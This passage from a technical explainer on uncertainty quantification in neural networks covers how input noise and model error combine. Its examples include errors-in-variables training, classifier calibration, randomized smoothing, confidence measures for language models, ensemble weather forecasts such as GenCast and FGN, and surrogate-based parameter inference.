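| Sensor noise in use | Old measured error | Old error plus propagated noise | Actual error | Error after retraining with the new sensor |
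|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.42 |

With the noisier sensor, a 95% interval based on the old error covers the true value about 71% of the time. With a perfect sensor, the old error is more than twice the actual error of 0.41. Almost all of that 0.41 comes from the network's wrong slope, and retraining with that sensor would reduce the error to 0.10.

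The subtraction is exact for a linear network and approximate for a nonlinear one. If the new sensor is noisier, a simpler method that works for any network is to add random noise to the stored calibration readings, to imitate the new sensor, and measure the errors again. Raising the noise standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0 requires added noise with a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This method doesn't work for a less noisy sensor, because the noise in the stored readings can't be removed.

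### Training that allows for noisy inputs

Errors-in-variables training treats each true input in the training data as another unknown, in order to learn how the output depends on the true inputs instead of the noisy readings.

W. A. Wright developed a Bayesian method for neural networks with noisy inputs, first described in Wright (1998). Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000) gave a fuller account in *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*. When the input noise is small and symmetric, their method adds to the usual Bayesian error bar a term that depends on the variance of the noise. For the general case, they used a Markov chain to sample the true inputs and the weights jointly. The chain is a sequence of random steps that visits each combination in proportion to its probability. This let them recover the relationship between the noise-free input and the output. They demonstrated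 the method on a noisy sine wave and on a network that predicts how strongly the sea reflects a satellite's radar, given the wind.

The number of unknowns makes this sampling difficult. With 10,000 training examples and two wind components in each, the chain has to explore 20,000 unknown inputs as well as the weights. Cornford, Ramage and Nabney worked on the same kind of radar in *A scatterometer neural network sensor model with input noise* and found that this sampling required too much computation. They searched for the single most probable solution instead, which by itself doesn't give the uncertainty in the weights.

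Martin and Elster avoid the long chain by drawing new candidates for the true inputs at every training step:

1. For each training example, draw several possible true inputs around the reading. They used five.
2. Run each candidate through the network and calculate the probability density of the recorded answer.
3. Average these densities and adjust the weights to increase the logarithm of the average.

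Averaging the squared errors instead would penalize the network for every candidate that missed the answer, and so favour a flatter function. Averaging the densities requires only a few candidates to fit well. Training took about twice as long as usual.

The input noise can't be determined from the readings and answers alone. When Martin and Elster tried to learn it during training, it often shrank to zero. They therefore fix the ratio of input noise to target noise in advance. As they raised this ratio, the learned target noise fell because the input noise accounted for some of the same errors, so the method avoids counting those errors twice.

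The method doesn't always correct the slope. In the experiments, the candidate inputs were centred on the reading, which assumes that all true inputs are equally common. That suits the first test, where the inputs were evenly spread. In the straight-line example, where inputs near zero are more common, the learned slope would still be 1.6, and the method would only divide the error variance of 0.81 into 0.64 for input noise and 0.17 for everything else. To recover the slope of 2, the candidates must be centred on 0.8 times the reading with a variance of 0.2, which requires knowing how the true inputs are distributed.

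Martin and Elster measured how often 95% intervals contained the true function in two tests. The first used a curve with one peak, fitted to 300 noisy points, and the second used a function of five inputs, with 100,000 points. The ordinary network's intervals included only weight uncertainty, estimated with dropout. The figures are averages over 20 training runs.

| Input noise | Curve, weights only | Curve, with input noise | Five inputs, weights only | Five inputs, with input noise |
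|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 97% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.07 | 82% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 91% | 42% | 79% |

Coverage was as low as 42% without the input noise and rose to 79% when it was included. This gain came from wider intervals, since the predictions were no more accurate. Their root-mean-square error was almost the same for the curve and about 6% higher for the function of five inputs.

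The comparison changes both the training and the intervals, so the results are good evidence for including input noise but not for needing errors-in-variables training to do it. Martin and Elster didn't test an ordinary network with the input noise propagated through it, which might have achieved much of the same improvement. Even with the input noise, 79% is well short of 95%. Both networks also failed to reproduce the peak of the one-peaked curve, and neither interval allows for this kind of error in shape.

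Later work includes a version of the approach that scales to larger problems (Martin, Elster and Faller, 2023). *Error-in-variables modelling for operator learning* (Patel, Manickam and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as the temperature at every point of an object.

A simpler method for Gaussian processes converts the input noise into extra target noise. *Development of an uncertainty-aware equation of state for gold* (2025) uses the linear rule to do this for each training point, so points on steep parts of the curve get less weight. On a straight line, every point gets the same extra variance, so the method doesn't correct a flattened slope.

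### Which terms to add

If the training and calibration inputs were clean, as with simulations or laboratory instruments, the measured model error contains no sensor noise. One should then propagate the noise of the sensor in use through the network and add the resulting variance to that of the model error. If the model term comes from an ensemble, nested sampling includes the interaction between input noise and model error. In the straight-line example, a network trained on clean inputs learns the slope of 2. With a sensor noise of 0.5, its error is √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.00. If the true inputs are known to have variance 1, multiplying each reading by 0.8 before giving it to the network reduces the error to 0.90. A network trained on clean inputs can be adapted in this way to any sensor whose noise is known.

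When the same input noise is present in training, calibration and use, the errors on held-out data already include its effect, so adding a separate term for it would count it twice. Propagating the noise through the network is still useful for deciding whether to buy a better sensor. In the example, a perfect sensor would remove 0.64 of the 0.81 without retraining and 0.80 with retraining.

If the noise in use differs from the noise in the calibration data, one has to replace the old noise contribution rather than add the new one to it. For a noisier sensor, one can add noise to the stored readings and measure the errors again. For a better sensor, one can subtract the difference in propagated variance as a temporary estimate, but to get the full benefit one has to retrain the network, either on new readings or with an errors-in-variables method that uses the actual distribution of the inputs.

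## How do the two enter a classifier's confidence?

A classifier outputs a label, such as "forest" or "cropland". A label can't be wrong by a numerical amount, so engineers express the classifier's uncertainty as a probability for each label. Those probabilities should reflect both input noise and model error, but the usual tests of whether a label is trustworthy respond mostly to input noise.

### Logits, softmax and calibration

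The last layer of a classifying network gives each class a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits a₁, …, a_K into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(aₖ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_K)).

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on a, the first class's logit minus the second's. The first class's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which is 50% when a is 0, 88% when a is 2 and 98% when a is 4. The classifier's confidence is the higher of the two probabilities.

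Softmax makes a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, but it doesn't make them match how often the classifier is right. A classifier is calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. A common way to improve calibration is to divide all the logits by one number, chosen to fit the labels of held-out cases. For two classes with logits of 4 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. The most likely class stays the same, so the classifier's answers don't change.

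Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on records from the Mediterranean, where about 5 fire cases occur for every 10 million others. A network could hardly learn from that mix, so the data set has one fire for every two other cases. If the data set differed from reality only in this proportion, a well-calibrated 50% on it would correspond to a real chance of about one in a million. The output can still rank places by danger, but it is not the literal chance of a fire.

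### Why averaging lowers confidence

For a classifier, Monte Carlo sampling averages the probabilities over the possible true inputs, and nested sampling also averages them over the networks. Suppose there are two classes and the logit averages 4.

| What the average includes | Standard deviation of the logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 98.2% |
| Input noise | 1 | 97.2% |
| Disagreement between networks | 3 | 87.4% |
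| Both, if independent | 3.2 | 86.5% |

The confidence falls because the softmax curve is nearly flat close to 100%. Raising the logit from 4 to 7 adds only 1.7 percentage points, while lowering it from 4 to 1 removes 25. The confidence falls only if one averages the probabilities, since averaging the logits would give 4 again, which corresponds to 98.2%.

Someone who assumed a perfect network would report 97% here instead of about 87%. Even 87% may be too high, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the networks share. If the evidence favours neither class, and a flaw in the training data raised every network's logit by 4, the averaged confidence is still 87% but the answer is right only half the time.

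Averaging can also lower the confidence too much. As in regression, if the network was trained on equally noisy readings, its 98.2% already accounts for the sensor noise, so averaging counts that noise twice.

In the wildfire study, the best model combined uncertain weights with learned noise in the logits. For next-day forecasts, its calibration error was 2.1% lower than that of an ordinary network.

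### A metrological framework for classifiers

The GUM, the measurement guide discussed earlier, covers numerical quantities. Its companion vocabulary has a term for a class label, "nominal property", but neither document explains how to evaluate a label's uncertainty. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing this uncertainty as the full list of class probabilities, averaged over the plausible settings of the model's parameters.

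They name five sources of uncertainty. Errors in the training data, the choice of model and uncertain parameters all lead to model error. The fourth source, noise in the new input, is input noise. The fifth, that the inputs may not determine the class, corresponds to target noise.

People often want a single number for uncertainty instead of a list of class probabilities. Bilson and colleagues require this number to be zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Several formulas meet these requirements, but they can give different results. Suppose one classifier gives 50% to the first of six classes and 10% to each of the others, while a second gives 50% to the first, 46% to the second and 1% to each of the other four. Both have a confidence, or highest probability, of 50%. Their entropies, −Σ pₖ log pₖ divided by the largest possible value,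 are 0.84 and 0.50. The second is lower because that classifier gives very little probability to four of the classes.

All these numbers are calculated from the stated probabilities, so they are wrong if the probabilities are wrong. The framework's two case studies allow a check. The first used a statistical model, not a neural network, to classify land cover in Scotland from satellite images. It treated four of the five sources explicitly and represented input noise by simulating each pixel's readings 25 times with different assumed levels of haze. The second used a neural network with dropout to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from the light sensors in wearable devices. It was tested on patients who weren't in the training data.

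The stated error rate below is 100% minus the average confidence, which follows from the published average of one of the summary statistics.

| Test | Stated error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Land cover, same year as training | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Land cover, following year | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation, new patients | 14% | 21% |

Every stated error rate is too low, even though both models average over uncertain parameters. Some of the land-cover "errors" may be mistakes in the labels, which came from older maps. But label mistakes don't easily explain why the actual error rate rose faster than the stated rate the following year.

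### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation averages a classifier's outputs over altered copies of one input, such as flipped, cropped or brightened versions of a photograph. Kondylatos and colleagues note that some methods use the variation among these outputs as a proxy for uncertainty. If the alterations imitate the sensor's noise, the procedure is ordinary Monte Carlo propagation. Flips and crops usually don't imitate that noise, so the variation they produce measures how much the output depends on changes that shouldn't matter.

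A network's answer can barely change across altered copies of an input and still be wrong. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats sicker patients and places a metal marker in the corner of every image, so the network has learned to associate the marker with pneumonia. It gives a healthy patient from that hospital a 98% chance of pneumonia. Twenty copies of the image with different brightness and tilt all contain the marker, so the predictions all stay near 98%. Cropping out the corner would change the answer. Augmentation can expose a flaw like this only if one of the alterations affects the feature the network wrongly relies on, and whoever chooses the alterations may not know what that feature is.

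### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing goes further and proves that an answer is steady. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every value of the input, many times over, and returns the class that the original classifier gives most often. If that class comes up with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input shorter than

R = s Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative probability, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. R is the certified radius. With s = 0.25 and p = 99%, it is 0.58.

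Changing the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst case in the proof is a flat boundary between the winning class's copies and the rest, with the shift going straight towards the other side. The winning class's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), which reaches one half when r equals R.

This argument does not use the correct label. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has p = 1 for any noise, and because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, its radius is infinite on every image. In practice, p is estimated from a limited number of samples, which caps the radius. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the cap is about 3.8s, and the "cat" classifier gets this radius on every image. If cats are one of ten equally common classes, it is wrong on 90% of the images. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test images that a method both certifies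 and classifies correctly, which requires labels.

### Random noise and deliberate changes

The certificate covers deliberate changes, whose effect a variance doesn't bound. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the logit is 4. Raising a pixel by one unit raises the logit by 1 for half of the pixels and lowers it by 1 for the others. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel then gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The noise lowers the average confidence from 98% to 97% and flips the label about once in 32,000 tries.

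An attacker who also changes each pixel by 0.01, but chooses whether to raise or lower each one, lowers the logit by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, because the effects add up instead of mostly cancelling as they do with random noise. Both changes have a length of about 1, so the difference in their effect comes entirely from their direction.

Smoothing this classifier with s = 0.01 gives p = Φ(4) and a certified radius of 0.04, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with a different label (4/100). The random noise is typically 25 times as long as this distance but almost never changes the answer. A gauge maker worried about sensor noise can use the variance, but a bank worried about forged cheques needs something like the radius. Neither figure includes the chance that the original answer was wrong.

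### Agreement in language models

A language model applies softmax to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers often measure confidence by how much the model's answers agree. They ask the same question several times, or in several wordings, and group the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, and it is zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

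How often a language model's sampled answers agree depends partly on the temperature, a setting that divides the logits and lets users control how randomly tokens are chosen. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) lists this randomness as a source of uncertainty separate from ambiguous inputs and gaps in knowledge. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples then all agree about once in 2,000 tries. At a temperature of 0.1, they all agree 77% of the time, although the model hasn't learned anything new.

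For a language model, rewording a question is the closest equivalent to input noise. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) divides total uncertainty into variation between paraphrases and variation among answers sampled for one paraphrase, and labels the first part epistemic. In the terms used for other networks, that part is closer to propagated uncertainty, since the model stays fixed and only the input changes. It is zero when the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase, even if that answer is wrong.

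### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Hou and colleagues made an early attempt to separate ambiguity from ignorance in 2023, with a method called input clarification ensembling. As *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes it, the method generates several clarified versions of a question and combines the model's answers to them. It adapts a standard formula for ensembles, according to *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), with clarifications in place of networks:

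entropy of all the answers together = average entropy within each clarification + the rest.

The model's average uncertainty across clarified versions of a question measures how uncertain it remains once the question is clear. The rest of its total uncertainty is large when different clarifications lead to different answers, so it measures the question's ambiguity.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If the two clarifications count equally, three imaginary models would give these results, in bits:

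| Answers to the clarified questions | Total | Ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name for each film | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either name, at random, for both films | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Johansson, for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly distinguishes the first two models. The third is wrong about the 1967 film every time, yet both of its uncertainties are zero.

Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity also depends on the model, because a model with information about only one film can give only one answer. Their method, CircleClar, prompts a model for all plausible answers, has it write a clarified question for each, and then poses each clarified question several times. It keeps an answer if the model reliably gives it again. In seven of twelve combinations of model and data set, CircleClar recovered the set of valid answers better than any alternative they tried. But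 a model can also reliably repeat a false answer, which the method would not remove.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes the most controlled comparison, using 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one lacks a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?" The study tests 16 uncertainty measures on five models. A measure scores 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers first removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. For the incomplete questions, any answer other than a request for clarification counts as an error.

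| Measure | Single answer | Any of several answers | Single-answer and incomplete questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 measures got worse on average, for two opposite reasons. When eight animals are equally good answers, each gets a probability of at most 12.5%, so a correct answer looks uncertain. The models usually respond to a missing detail by picking one reading and repeating it, which makes the answer look certain. They almost never asked for clarification, perhaps partly because the prompt limited them to a short answer.

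Uncertainty measures are also poor at recognizing ambiguity. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), six measures were tested on questions that people had typed into a search engine. They scored an ambiguous question higher than a clear one only 54% to 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model's internal values did better, at 71% to 73%. Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity helped predict errors. For one model, it raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the table. The gain was much smaller when all six measures were already in use (0.56 to 0.57).

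The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Relevant documents can supply a fact the model lacks, but when a question is ambiguous, often only the user can supply the missing detail. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), giving models relevant documents raised their average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones.

### How often are models consistently wrong?

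In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a model's wrong main answer as a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. They compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Semantic entropy ranked an inconsistent error as more uncertain than a correct answer 82–92% of the time, but a self-consistent error only 36–54% of the time. This drop is almost true by definition, because self-consistent errors have no variation to detect. Detectors trained on the models' internal values also got worse, falling from 86–96% to 75–86%, which is more informative.

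Common misconceptions cause a similar problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 58% of the time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models also made highly certain errors on questions for which they had the correct information, so missing knowledge is not the only cause of such errors.

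*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the highest rate of confident errors. It analyzes 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course. OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-4.1 answered difficult four-option science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The course didn't record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with a known version also found high agreement and 48% accuracy. Some of the agreement was due to an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error are wide with so few questions. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions.

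Newer models usually generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect by switching reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions). For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore makes errors rarer, but it also makes agreement between samples less useful for finding the errors that remain.

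Asking a different model is a stronger check than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors of a larger model from another developer. Adding a second model's internal values to their detectors raised the 75–86% to 81–93%. But Ding found that when gpt-4.1 and one of three Claude models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, against 27% to 38% expected by chance. The two findings are compatible because the 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model often disagrees with a confident error, but when it agrees, both may have made the same mistake.

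## What happens when the output feeds another calculation?

A network's output is often the input to another calculation. For example, forecasters predict next week's weather by running a network that predicts the next few hours, then repeatedly running it on its own latest prediction. The model error of each run becomes input noise for the next. Propagating only the uncertainty in the first input leaves out the model error that each run adds.

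### Errors over many steps

Suppose a network predicts a quantity one step ahead, and each step multiplies any existing error by 0.9. If the starting value has a standard deviation of 1, propagating that uncertainty through 20 steps gives a standard deviation of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the forecast seems to become more certain with each step.

If each step also adds an independent model error with a variance of 0.25, the variance follows the Kalman filter's prediction step:

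new variance = 0.81 × old variance + 0.25.

After 20 steps the standard deviation is 1.15, over nine times the propagated figure, and almost none of it comes from the starting value.

Model errors may not be independent. Suppose the network is 0.5 too high at every step. The squared error per step is still 0.25, but the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. They reach 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 4.4. The table gives the root-mean-square error, including the error from the starting value.

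| Model error at each step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Independent, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Always 0.5 too high | 1.03 | 2.13 | 4.39 |

Independent errors and a constant bias give the same figure after one step, so the two can't be distinguished by the size of the one-step errors. Adding a variance at each step represents independent errors but not a constant bias. Running the network from many starting values wouldn't reveal the bias either, because that requires comparing 20-step predictions with what actually happened.

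Errors can also grow. If each step multiplied them by 1.1, the starting deviation would reach 6.7 after 20 steps, and the independent model errors would raise the total to 9.9. Errors in weather forecasts behave more like this, until they are as large as the weather's natural variation.

### The spread-to-error ratio

Weather forecasting provides good evidence on repeated prediction, because forecasters can check every forecast within days. A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state from satellites, weather stations and balloons. Errors in the analysis are input noise, and the forecasting network adds model error. The analysis also leaves out details smaller than its grid, so the same analysis can be followed by different weather, which is target noise.

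An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts, called members, that differ in their starting state, their network or the random numbers used along the way. To test whether the members differ by the right amount, forecasters calculate

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / error,

where M is the number of members, the spread is the square root of their average variance, and the error is the root-mean-square error of their mean. The first factor allows for the uncertainty in the mean of a limited number of members, and is only 1.01 for 50 of them. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the ratio is 1. When it is 0.5, the errors are about twice as large as the ensemble implies, and if they are normally distributed, a 95% interval has a coverage of about 67%.

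*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) notes that the ensembles weather services use often have too little spread. But a low ratio of spread to error can also come from bias, which raises the error without affecting the spread. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) therefore treats the ratio as a measure of spread only when bias is small. Like coverage, the ratio is an average, so a good ratio can hide overconfidence about storms.

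Forecasters usually treat a later analysis as the truth when they score a forecast. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) point out in *GenCast* that this favours ensembles with too little spread in the first hours. At the start, an ensemble would score perfectly if every member matched the analysis exactly, even though the analysis is uncertain.

### Varying only the starting state

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, always gives the same forecast for the same starting state. Price and colleagues made an ensemble from it by varying the starting state, which is ordinary Monte Carlo propagation. They used an existing set of alternative analyses and added random changes to increase the spread. The ensemble was still overconfident for almost all variables and forecast lengths.

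They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast's whole distribution with the outcome. Lower scores are better. GraphCast's ensemble beat ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on only 27% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast length, mostly for short forecasts.

The spread is low partly because model error is missing, and perhaps also because the network responds too weakly to changes in its input. Training to minimize squared error rewards a network for predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which looks like a blurred weather map. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this blurring wipes out small differences between starting states before they can grow. It compares networks with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion weights. The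 largest was the least blurred, and its ensemble had the ratio closest to 1. The networks also differed in how coarsely they represented the atmosphere internally, so size may not fully explain the result.

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of varying the starting state on three networks, using 50-member ensembles. All the ensembles narrowed the gap to ENS and to a network trained to give probabilities, but none closed it. The choice of network mattered more than how the starting state was varied. Simple random noise did about as well as methods that look for the fastest-growing errors.

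The size of that noise came from trying several values, not from an estimate of the error in the analysis. Larger starting variations can make up for missing model error, but only at one forecast length. In the example with the factor of 0.9, the starting deviation would have to be 9.4 instead of 1 to give the correct spread of 1.15 after 20 steps. The ensemble would then be far too wide for most of the forecast.

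### Varying the network as well

Mahesh and colleagues trained 29 copies of their largest network from different random weights. For the starting states, they used bred vectors, which they made by running a network from two slightly different states, taking the difference between the forecasts, shrinking it and repeating the process. This picks out errors that grow quickly. They then compared three ensembles:

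| What varies | Members | Where the spread is too small |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 29 | Early in the forecast |
| The starting state | 58 | At 3 to 5 days |
| Both | 58 | Mainly early in the forecast |

One would expect this if errors in the starting state dominate at first and model error builds up later. For the combined ensemble, the ratio approached 1 in longer forecasts. On four of the five variables tested, its CRPS was about as good as that of an ENS forecast with a lead time 12 to 18 hours longer.

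Each member uses its own network throughout its forecast, so the ensemble can represent persistent errors that differ between networks. In the scalar example, if the networks' constant biases averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread of the forecasts after 20 steps would correctly be about 4.4. But the ensemble adds no new randomness at each step, and like any ensemble it can't show a bias that all its networks share.

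Adding ensemble members doesn't remove that limitation. For *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh and colleagues made 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023, using 256 starting states for each of the 29 networks. This gives far better estimates of how often the ensemble produces rare events, such as extreme heat. If the networks make heatwaves too mild, though, the ensemble's probability of extreme heat will be precise but too low.

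### Networks trained to give probabilities

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, draws new random numbers at every 12-hour step and uses them to generate one possible next state of the atmosphere. Repeated runs from the same starting state therefore give different forecasts. Price and colleagues trained it to reproduce the range of outcomes in past weather, so its randomness can account for both target noise and some of its own model error, much as a learned noise output includes bias.

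GenCast's ratio was close to 1 from the second or third day, and its CRPS was significantly better than ENS's on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The ensemble also used the alternative analyses to vary its starting states. GenCast has only one set of weights, so the ensemble doesn't show how much retraining the network would change the forecast.

The extra random changes to the starting state helped GraphCast but made GenCast worse, except at the smallest sizes. This suggests that in GraphCast they partly represented model error, which GenCast already represents with its own randomness. Adding them to GenCast would then count the same uncertainty twice.

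*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, which combines four separately trained networks with fresh noise at each six-hour step. The noise consists of only 32 random numbers, which affect the calculations everywhere on the globe at once. Each network makes 14 forecasts. FGN's ratio was close to 1 at all forecast lengths, and its CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average.

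A simpler version with one network of GenCast's size was 2.7% better than GenCast. Training it on its own repeated predictions raised this to 4%. The full version has four networks, each larger and taking shorter steps, so the results don't isolate the benefit of using several.

Training several networks can also introduce errors. During development, one of the four networks produced some unstable forecasts for a year kept out of training, so Alet and colleagues replaced it.

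FGN uses the analysis as its starting state without varying it. Its ratio can still be near 1 because the test also uses an analysis as the truth, and because the learned noise may cover some of the effect of analysis errors. But that noise can only reflect the quality of the analyses FGN was trained on.

Randomness in a forecasting network doesn't automatically increase when its input becomes less reliable. *HealDA* (2026) gives an example, in which a network called HealDA produced an analysis directly from observations, and a probabilistic network called FCN3 started its forecasts from that analysis. These forecasts were less accurate than those started from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, usually trailing them by less than a day, but their spread was effectively the same. The ratio of spread to error was significantly below that of ENS for much of the forecast, which the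 researchers attribute to HealDA giving only one starting state.

### Separating the two sources of spread

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, put randomness into both stages of Aardvark Weather, a system that forecasts directly from observations. Its encoder network turns the observations into a starting state, and its processor network steps that state forward in time. They added learned noise to the encoder and used dropout in the processor, with different units switched off at each step. They ran seven dropout runs for each of seven noise draws, giving 49 forecasts, and used this nested sampling to separate the variance from each source. The table gives the spread from each source divided by the error, averaged over six weather variables.

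| Source of spread | Day 1 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the starting state | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Dropout in the processor | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Both | 1.03 | 0.93 |

The variances add, so uncertainty in the starting state contributes about 13% of the total variance on day 1 and 5% on day 10. If the errors are normal, 95% intervals based only on that uncertainty would contain the true value about 53% of the time on day 1 and 30% on day 10.

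The total spread is more trustworthy than the split. At the start of the forecast, before the processor runs, the ratio is only 0.60, so the encoder's noise accounts for about 36% of the squared error there. Almeida and colleagues tuned the dropout stage to score well on whole forecasts, so it probably makes up for some of the missing uncertainty in the starting state. Their comparison with ENS also suggests that the starting state matters more than the split indicates. The system's CRPS was 71% worse than ENS's on day 1 but only 9% to 17% worse by day 10, and they attribute the especially large gaps for air pressure to errors in the starting state.

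A weather centre would therefore need more than this table to decide whether to buy more balloons or train a better network. Almeida and colleagues also withheld some of the observations and found that the encoder's noise behaved as uncertainty from observations should. Tests like this can directly measure how much an extra source of data improves the forecast.

### Replacing a simulation inside an inference

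Scientists also use networks to infer the causes of measurements. They choose values for the unknown parameters, simulate what the instruments would record, compare the result with the real data and try again, often millions of times. Replacing the simulator with a surrogate network makes each simulation much faster, but the network's errors affect which parameter values seem to fit.

Suppose a simulation outputs 2p for a parameter p, and a measurement of that output is 10.0 with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The correct estimate of p is 5.0 ± 0.1. If the surrogate's output is 0.6 too high, the best fit is 4.7 ± 0.1, which is three standard deviations too low. Averaging 100 measurements would narrow the uncertainty to ± 0.01 but leave the estimate at 4.7, which would then be 30 standard deviations too low. The shift is larger when the simulation's output changes less with p. If the output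 were 0.2p, the same surrogate error would shift the estimate by 3 instead of 0.3.

Grandón and Sellentin (2022), in *Bayesian Error Propagation for Neural-Net Based Parameter Inference*, correct for such errors with cases kept out of training. Let x be the data, g(p) the surrogate's output, e the average of the simulation's output minus the surrogate's, Σ the covariance of those errors and C the covariance of the measurement noise. Instead of assuming a perfect surrogate, they measure the misfit as

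(x − g(p) − e)ᵀ (C + Σ)⁻¹ (x − g(p) − e).

Subtracting e removes the average bias, and adding Σ accounts for the variation around it. (The paper as printed defines the first difference using the simulation's output, but the correction works only with the surrogate's output.) In the example, e is −0.6. If the surrogate's error varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected estimate is 5.0 ± 0.18.

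They tested this on the matter power spectrum, which describes how strongly matter clumps at different scales. The unknowns were the expansion rate of the universe and the densities of ordinary and dark matter. They trained one network well, with typical errors of about 3%, and deliberately trained another badly, with typical errors of about 30%. They obtained e and Σ from another 10,000 simulations.

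| Network | Error ignored | Error included |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Close to the result from the real simulation | Slightly wider range |
| Inaccurate | True values excluded | True values included, in a much wider range |

The accurate network's success depended on the data being noisy. The paper describes the noise at each scale as having a standard deviation as large as the signal, so a 3% error hardly mattered. Combining 100 such points would reduce the noise to 10%, which is still larger than 3% but well below a shared error of 30%. Future surveys will be much more precise, so even the accurate network's error could matter for them.

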